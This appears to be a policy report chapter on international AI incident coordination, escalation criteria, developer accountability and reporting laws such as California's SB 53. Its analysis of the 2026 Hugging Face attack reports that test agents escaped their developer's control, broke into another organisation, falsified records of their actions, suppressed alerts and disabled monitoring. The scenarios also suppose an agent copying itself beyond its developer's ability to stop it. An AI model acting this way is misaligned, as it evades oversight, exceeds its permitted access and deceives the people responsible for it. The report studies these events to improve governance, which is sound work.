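### Bodies that study, test and act

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The panel assesses evidence and has no regulatory role, according to the United Nations' *AI explained*. It released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026. According to Mila, a Quebec research institute founded by panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries with no frontier AI developers. The panel warned that AI is far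 outpacing governments' ability to regulate it, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member. They will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue can help countries agree on terms and priorities, but it can't run an emergency response because its meetings are ten months apart.

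On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in the city. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance.

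The AI security institutes have their own network, which ten members founded in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members test models together and compare methods so that their results are comparable across countries.

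The table adds two older institutions that have legal powers.

| Body | Members | Role | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Studies | None |
| Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discusses | None |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Promotes cooperation | Enforcement is not among its stated aims |
| Network of AI security institutes | Ten founding members | Tests | None as a network |
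| European Commission | Acts for 27 countries | Regulates | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Acts on threats to peace | Can bind all UN members, but five countries have a veto |

The bodies that know most about frontier models have no power to order anyone to stop one. The Commission does, but only within the EU market. The Security Council has the widest legal reach, but the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers. The two countries also belong to different organisations, since China was not a founder of the institutes' network and the United States was not a founder of WAICO. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO as part of a Chinese alternative to an American approach centred on export controls, which will make it harder for WAICO to be a neutral coordinator.

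### When does an incident become international?

Whoever coordinates will need a rule for deciding which incidents to handle. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for officials to apply in order. Officials then escalate the incident, which starts an international response; send an alert, which gives other countries information or support; or take no international action.

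Suppose an AI agent controlling the pumps of a Marenian water company misreads a maintenance notice and cuts off water to a town of 20,000 people for six hours. Staff switch the agent off and restore the supply. They then discover that it had also scheduled a dangerous dose of chlorine, which an engineer cancelled minutes before it was due. The agent runs on a foreign developer's model, and water companies in other countries use the same one.

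| Criterion | Answer in Marenia | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, the logs show the agent's commands | Continue |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, the framework excludes no sector | Continue |
| 3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? | No | Continue |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Not as far as Marenia knows | Assess it alone |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | It reaches perhaps Level 3 of 5, and the threshold is Level 4 | Continue |
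| 6. Does its spread call for an international response? | No, staff have stopped it, and Marenia knows of no harm abroad | Continue |
| 7. Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | No | Continue |
| 8. Was there a severe near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Yes, the chlorine | Send an alert |

Suppose the same model caused a similar failure in neighbouring Tessia 19 days earlier. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a technical cause if they happen within about 30 days. They allow 60 days when the incidents involve a similar use or group of users, and 90 days when different models behave in the same harmful way, because such patterns take longer to notice. The Marenian and Tessian failures would therefore count as one cluster. Since the cluster has harmed people in two countries, officials would escalate it at the sixth step.

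If Tessia had not disclosed its failure, Marenia would send only an alert, so the criteria work only if countries already share incident reports. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that even well-designed rules fail without common definitions and the right data.

The third criterion applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. Officials escalate at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can stop its system. California's law, by contrast, generally counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer can detect the theft of its weights but may never learn who was hurt. If the water company's agent had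 copied itself and its developer could not say whether it could stop the copies, Marenia would have escalated without waiting for a second town to lose its water.

Gomez and colleagues measure irreversible harm with a number, D, which is the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Officials estimate D at four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring society. If they can't regain control, D is 1 at that layer and the two after it. Early in an incident, officials use the highest value that fits the evidence. This follows reasoning from environmental economics that a government can call off an unnecessary response but can't recover an option it lost by waiting.

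Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three needed no international action. These results depend on the team's own judgement, and the sample is small. Read literally, the sixth criterion is also too sensitive, because any confirmed harm in two countries, however slight, leads to escalation. An AI tool that overcharged one customer in Marenia and one in Tessia would qualify. Adding a minimum level of harm to this criterion would prevent that and make officials less likely to start ignoring escalations.

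A shared rule would still be an improvement, since Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. But Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution would apply the criteria or which would respond.

### Would a crisis bring countries together?

Some researchers expect governments to settle who should coordinate between countries only after a serious crisis. In a Chatham House report, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding cooperation on frontier AI is nearly impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Other countries worry more about losing access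 to AI than about controlling it. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation, though only for a short time.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the most cooperation. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so their governments wanted the same thing. Central banks and finance ministries already had experts and emergency powers. Governments made the G20 their main forum for economic policy, turned an existing forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and agreed on new capital rules for banks. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

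The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Companies and the recently created National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally and quickly, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally beyond clearer norms about which targets are off-limits, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

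Despite its scale, Covid-19 largely failed to force countries to cooperate. Governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and distrusted each other's experts. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency but not enforce a common response. Important commitments in the later Pandemic Agreement, such as fair access to vaccines, are still not binding.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis mostly strengthens institutions that already exist. A network that governments start building during the crisis comes too late to shape the first response, and perhaps too late to shape the rules that follow. They recommend preparing draft treaties, emergency channels between governments, and cross-border teams of technical experts. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down certain greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, as a precedent for the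 drafts. An American-led text was ready years before it was politically possible to adopt it.

The cases give stronger support to the advice to prepare than to the prediction that a crisis will produce agreement. By the report's own analysis, cooperation is most likely when harm falls equally on all the major powers and nobody disputes the cause. An AI crisis may well meet neither condition. If a model from an American developer disabled Chinese banks, the Chinese government would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and the US government might not know either. That would resemble Covid-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis. The Kigali Amendment shows that governments can agree without a sudden disaster. If the first large crisis is irreversible, lessons learned afterwards will have limited use.

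### Four possible coordinators

| Candidate | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Shared evidence, and warnings that reach every country | Slow, and dependent on agreement between rivals |
| Club of AI powers | Common safeguards and control of the chip supply among allies | Leaves out China if the United States leads it |
| Network of AI security institutes | Technical diagnosis and tracing | No emergency mandate and no power to give orders |
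| US–China agreement | Restraining the race between the two leading countries | Little trust, and no voice for anyone else |

The argument for the UN is that an escaped model can reach any country, so every country should have a part in the response. At the launch of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and citizens would lose influence over the outcome if AI kept advancing before countries had agreed on common rules (United Nations, 2026). The usual reply is that the UN can act only as fast as its most reluctant member. That is a good reason not to let it command an emergency response, but a weaker reason to stop it from passing on warnings, which requires no vote.

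A club of countries could act faster because its members already cooperate. The American-led Pax Silica brings countries together around supply chains and economic security. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the view that shared interests might eventually hold a coalition together better than shared values. Pax Silica's members could refuse to sell chips to a country that ignored common safeguards. But such a threat could look like an attempt to hold China back, and could encourage it to build its own supply chain faster.

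The institutes' network is the most promising body to coordinate emergency work. Its members employ people who can examine a frontier model, and several have agreements with developers. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that the network host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. This would require governments to give the institutes a formal role in crises, money for night shifts and a direct line to national emergency agencies. The network would also need a contact in Beijing, because it could trace an escaped model to a Chinese server.

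None of these three could stop the United States and China from racing each other. That would require an agreement between the two governments, whether or not others joined.

### Plan A: a deal between the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which six researchers published in July 2026. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, told as a story, rather than a forecast. In the story, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *A short summary of AI 2040* sets out the first steps:

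1. Each country publicly declares its AI computing.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models, while data centres continue to run existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that make AI research public.

Dozens of companies in several countries then catch up with the leaders, and all of them advance slowly together. The two powers discourage cheating through what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each can destroy the computing the other would need to race ahead. To make the threat credible, the plan puts much of the computing in countries outside the deal, within reach of both sides' armed forces, as *5 Plan A scenarios* describes.

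Neither government trusts the other, so Plan A relies on verification. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide, which makes both easier to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could begin with simple methods, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They would need physical access to the sites. Chips that report their own location would require fewer visits, but engineers would have to develop the mechanism and protect it against tampering. China would also accept chip counts more readily than inspections of its model weights.

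According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of chips, needs one to two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes that untraceable computing won't be feasible for about ten years. The untracked 1.5% would matter more as algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a trend in which the computing needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for four years, a task that once needed every chip in the world would need 1/3⁴ of them, or about 1.2%, so a government that had secretly gathered all the untracked chips could carry it out.

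This calculation is pessimistic because progress in algorithms would probably slow during a pause, and one country is unlikely to hold all the untracked chips or to power them unnoticed. Honest countries would also have better algorithms and far more chips. But Plan A makes research public, so a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries. Verification would therefore delay a secret project, but inspectors would have to keep improving.

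Plan A's assumptions about incentives are weaker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether states accept an agreement can depend on whether they can check compliance. But checking compliance doesn't settle what each side gets. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. These concessions would make the deal attractive in Beijing but hard to accept in Washington. If the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the deal as a way of holding it back.

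The AI Futures Project's answer depends on its expectation that people would lose control of superintelligent AI no matter who built it first. An American president who shared that belief would have little to lose by giving up the lead, but one who thought the United States could win the race and stay in control would have a great deal to lose.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the plan details how governments would see each other's computing, but not how they would make decisions together. If American testers thought a model safe enough for further training and Chinese testers disagreed, somebody would have to decide whether to stop. Other critics fear that tracking chips would amount to mass surveillance, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes this. The surveillance objection is weaker, since most of the chips concerned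 are in data centres, not people's homes.

The United States and China could start with smaller steps. In November 2023 they recognised the need for formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. An emergency line between the two countries' testers would be easier still to set up, because neither side would have to give up a lead in AI to use it.

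### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer and would not be party to a deal between two powers, though it would affect them. Under Plan A, some of them would host the data centres. Marenia might gain investment and bargaining power by hosting them, but two foreign armed forces would be ready to destroy the data centres on its territory. Marenia would have good reason to demand its own inspectors and a say in any decision to attack.

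Some of these countries have influence despite their lack of developers. Wilkinson and colleagues note that states such as Singapore, Switzerland and the Netherlands can offer neutral places to negotiate, cast deciding votes or control essential parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. For poorer countries, which have less to bargain with, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis hubs and shared facilities for investigating incidents. These poorer countries can also join WAICO, which is open to every sovereign state but is based in one of the two rival powers.

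The main argument against including every country is that it would make a response slower and less secure. If a warning describing an unrepaired software flaw went to more than 190 governments, it would probably reach attackers too. A coordinator could reduce this risk by telling every country which system to disconnect but giving the technical details only to those who can repair the flaw.

A warning also helps only if someone receives it and knows what to do. In July, Guterres promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI. Countries could also share the capacity they already have. If Tessia had only two specialists, it could pay for a place on Marenia's night desk instead of staffing its own.

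## How is accountability assigned, and does it hold?

If Tessia pays for a place on Marenia's night desk and nobody answers the phone during an attack, both countries will want to know who was responsible. Several governments now have laws that hold AI developers accountable for failures, but California's law did not apply to the best-known incident of 2026. Governments also have to account for their own preparations, though usually only after a disaster.

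### The four parts of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship. One party has to explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. This requires four things:

- a named duty;
- someone who must explain how they carried it out;
- someone entitled to ask;
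- a consequence if the answer is bad.

Suppose Marenian law makes the head of the emergency agency responsible for keeping a tested list of contacts at every large developer. Each year a parliamentary committee asks the head when staff last called those contacts, and it can recommend dismissal if staff have never called them. If the law said only that "the government" should keep a list, no particular person would have to appear before the committee. If the committee could not see the call records, it would have to rely on the head's word. If a bad answer had no consequences, the head could give the same answer the next year.

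AI makes accountability harder to assign because many people contribute to what a system does. One company trains a model, another rents out the servers, a third gives an agent its passwords, and an employee types the instruction. Each step may be harmless by itself. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty among public officials in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands.

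When agents cause harm, it may also be that nobody intended it. The main US law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no OpenAI employee ordered or intended the company's agents to enter Hugging Face. But people did decide to test the models with fewer safeguards, connect them to a shared internal service and clear their message board without finding out what it was for. Those people can be asked to explain their decisions, even if nobody can explain everything the agents did.

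### Responsibility according to control

Qiao and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. Suppose a Marenian hospital uses an agent to order medicines, and the agent buys the whole national supply of a scarce drug. If the developer's tests had shown that the model misread quantities, the developer should answer for not warning its customers. The hospital should answer for letting the agent place orders of any size without approval.

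Dividing liability between developers and hospitals works better than assigning it all to one of them. Hospitals would have little reason to limit what their agents could do if developers always paid, but making hospitals pay every time would hold them liable for faults they had no way to find.

A company can choose to have less control or information, for example by keeping no logs. Responsibility therefore has to cover what a company could reasonably have known and controlled. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how customers use it and can switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If responsibility depended only on current control, a developer could escape it by publishing the weights.

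A better approach is to ask who had control at each decision:

| Decision | Who controls it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The developer | Testing the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them |
| Changing the model | Whoever retrains it | New abilities and missing safeguards |
| Distributing copies | Websites that host the files | Acting on credible warnings |
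| Running the model | Cloud companies and deployers | Access limits, logs and shutting it down |
| Using it to cause harm | The user | The harm |

The developer would still be responsible for dangers it could have foreseen when it published the model, but not for every later crime committed with it. Making developers pay for all misuse would probably stop them from publishing capable models. Defenders need some of these models, as Hugging Face did in July.

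The law does not yet reflect this division. California's safety law appears to count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself uses the very large amount of computing the law specifies. A small firm that cheaply removed the safeguards from a published model would then have no duty to report an incident, although it would know most about the dangerous version. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

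### What the law requires of developers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's. Both states place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

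The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The other, in Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | August 2026 in the original Act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
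| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents, most of which must involve death or injury | Critical safety incidents, defined in similar terms | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of essential services |
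| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new state oversight office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The authority in the country where the incident happened |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for major disruption of essential services |
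| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not routine, but the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | Not required after an incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each country |

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits beginning in 2028. An annual audit could show that a company's monitoring was weak, but it would rarely catch an attack in progress.

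For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's would be $600 million. Managers at such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about California's fine.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable by letting California fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework or making misleading statements about it. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The watchdog could not sue under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties in court.

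Employees can supply information that a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who saw agents exchanging messages might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

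The public will learn little from the reports because California and New York both exempt them from public records laws. California will publish a yearly summary without company names starting in January 2027. Secrecy is reasonable for unrepaired flaws, but it leaves a few officials to judge whether a company's explanation is good enough. New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. States could share the work by exchanging confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

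### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators at a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

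| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | The damage was far smaller |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
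| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

After Snow spoke, METR published its finding that some agents had falsified records of their actions. Because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, a lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a test designed to provoke it. The state would still have to show that the deception helped the agents evade OpenAI's controls or monitoring and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to prove about an attack that did little damage.

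The gap was partly deliberate. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reported that they also weakened a provision on hacking, requiring companies to report hacking only when it caused physical harm.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, because a small office can't investigate everything, but a reporting duty that begins only after someone is injured does little to help anyone prepare. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the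 claim.

California also doesn't know how well companies follow the current law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

OpenAI notified European authorities, but it is also debatable whether the EU's AI Act required it to do so. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and the main model in the attack was internal.

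### How GovAI would change incident reporting

In its September 2026 brief, GovAI makes seven recommendations for closing the gaps in EU and American state rules. The table applies each one to the July attack.

| Recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when a team saw agents reach the internet |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The rules would have applied to a model that OpenAI never meant to release |
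| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's own response, which METR agreed not to do |
| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face might have learned at once whose agents they were |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators would have had a guaranteed minimum of evidence |
| Test safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI's staff might have had less reason to fear reporting the first signs |
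| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Other developers could have looked for the same weakness in their own systems |

Near-miss reporting would add the most information, but it could overwhelm a small office. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each had 80 such cases in a year, each investigator in an office of four would receive 100. The workload would be manageable if developers filed a short form for each near miss and a full report only when officials asked for one.

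Regulators would also need a definition of "incident" that covers more than hacking. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents broadly, as events that caused harm or could have. OpenAI has proposed something much narrower. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model that sent the tip didn't need to break into anything.

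### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses two older and broader laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisance. A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with the community's rights or safety.

Nobody ordered the attack, but Bonta's main argument is that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He asks the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after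 the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying agents that act against instructions. He said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

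OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is a weak defence, since similar failures elsewhere don't show that its own tests were safe. The complaint is a better argument for legislation, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, whereas a statute would also cover its competitors.

The outcome is hard to predict. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought the state was stretching the law too far. Both cases also involved products that harmed many people, while the agents did limited damage. Bonta therefore needs to persuade the court that the danger from OpenAI's tests is continuing.

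The lawsuit has already shown that a right to ask for information can lead to disclosure. Bonta says OpenAI gave his office the figure of more than 80 losses of control, but answered his subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) mostly with public information and redacted documents. If so, even an official with legal powers may need months to learn what happened.

### Who pays for the damage?

California's lawsuit would not by itself compensate a company or person that an AI agent had harmed. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. The SAFE AI draft in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's comparison of the bills. If the final wording sets a strict rule, victims would have to prove only that the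 model caused the damage, but a weaker rule might still require them to prove carelessness.

Liability can give developers a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose that isolating a test properly costs a developer €2 million, and that without isolation there is a 5% chance that its agents will do €100 million of damage to other companies, for an expected damage of €5 million. Skipping isolation saves the developer €2 million if it isn't liable for the damage, but leaves it €3 million worse off on average if it is.

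This incentive fails for the largest disasters. If an agent caused €500 billion of damage and its developer had €50 billion, nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people, so the developer would have too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized losses, but for catastrophes governments need safety requirements that apply beforehand. A victim also can't sue until somebody has identified the agent's developer, so liability depends on the same tracing as an emergency response.

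### Do penalties keep companies silent?

Companies may hide failures if reporting them honestly leads to lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report sets out what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards failed. These details help other developers prevent the next incident, but they also help a prosecutor. According to Boone, Bonta's lawsuit mentions OpenAI's own October report that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

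Suppose a developer discovers an incident that would cost it €50 million in damages and fines if anyone found out. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance of discovery, so silence costs it €15 million on average, while reporting costs €50 million. To make reporting cheaper, a government would need to add a concealment penalty of about €117 million, since 0.3 × (50 + 117) is just over 50. If early reporting halved the developer's costs to €25 million, a penalty of about €34 million would be enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small in either case.

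These figures leave out reputation and conscience, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents without a strong legal incentive. Still, the example suggests that a government should both protect companies that report incidents promptly and heavily penalise those that hide them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise proposes safe harbours for companies that report and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

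Aviation has used protected reporting for decades. American pilots can report unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Victims can still sue for damages, but neither side can use the board's report as evidence.

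CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. A protected system for AI could combine such an agency with four rules:

- companies send reports to a body that does not prosecute them;
- protection applies only to prompt and truthful reports;
- companies lose it if they acted deliberately or recklessly;
- victims can still claim compensation.

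The United States currently separates these jobs poorly. In California, the attorney general can both handle incident reports and sue the companies that send them. At the federal level, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force also heads the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics can reasonably object that a safe harbour lets a careless company avoid punishment by reporting quickly. The exception for recklessness reduces this problem but creates arguments about what counts as reckless. The safest way to begin would be a trial limited to near misses, which leave no victims to compensate.

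### Who holds governments to account?

A government that fails to prepare can cause as much harm as a careless developer, but it rarely faces a fine. Voters are an unreliable check. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. It estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A minister who funds overnight staff before an AI emergency may therefore get little credit.

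Four institutions can ask more persistent questions:

| Institution | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Question ministers, withhold money, change the law | Members of the governing party may protect it |
| Audit office | Inspect records and compare promises with results | Needs a clear duty or standard to check against |
| Public inquiry | Require witnesses and documents, and reconstruct what happened | Usually begins after the disaster |
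| Court | Declare a failure unlawful and award compensation | Reluctant to make policy or set budgets |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had legal powers to obtain evidence, and it questioned former ministers and officials under oath. Its first report explained how officials had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic and recommended changes, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

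By law, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, and it cannot force the government to adopt its recommendations. Its first report came out in July 2024, four and a half years after the first British cases, and many of those responsible had left office by then. After an AI emergency, an inquiry on the same timetable would report on models that had been obsolete for years.

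Auditors and legislators can act earlier. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), Britain's National Audit Office reported that independent assessments had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government computer systems. One in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. These findings do not cover frontier models, but the same weaknesses would help an AI agent attack these systems.

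In its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator for waiting to see what would happen with AI. It recommended stress tests to check whether financial firms could cope with a market shock caused by AI. The committee could question the three bodies publicly but could not order them to run the tests. Its inquiry covered only finance, so it could not establish whether hospitals or water companies were better prepared.

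When agencies have a specific task, auditors can identify a failure to complete it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required US federal agencies to assess the technology's risks to critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 17 of these assessments and found that none had fully measured both how likely harm was and how severe it would be. President Trump cancelled the order the following month.

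To hold a government responsible, courts also need a clear duty, or at least a danger that officials already knew about. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to prepare for a mudslide in Tyrnauz. Officials had ignored expert warnings to repair a damaged dam and set up observation posts. A court could apply similar reasoning if a government ignored specific warnings about a dangerous AI agent. It would be much less likely to rule that a country should have hired 20 model testers instead of eight.

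Secrecy also makes accountability harder, because a published list of gaps could help an attacker. A government can let auditors with security clearance see the details and report them to a closed parliamentary committee, while telling the public how many gaps remain open and how long each has been open.

Marenia's parliament could start with the contact list, passing a law that names the official responsible for it and requires two unannounced tests a year. Auditors would choose the dates, call the developers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and publish how many answered.
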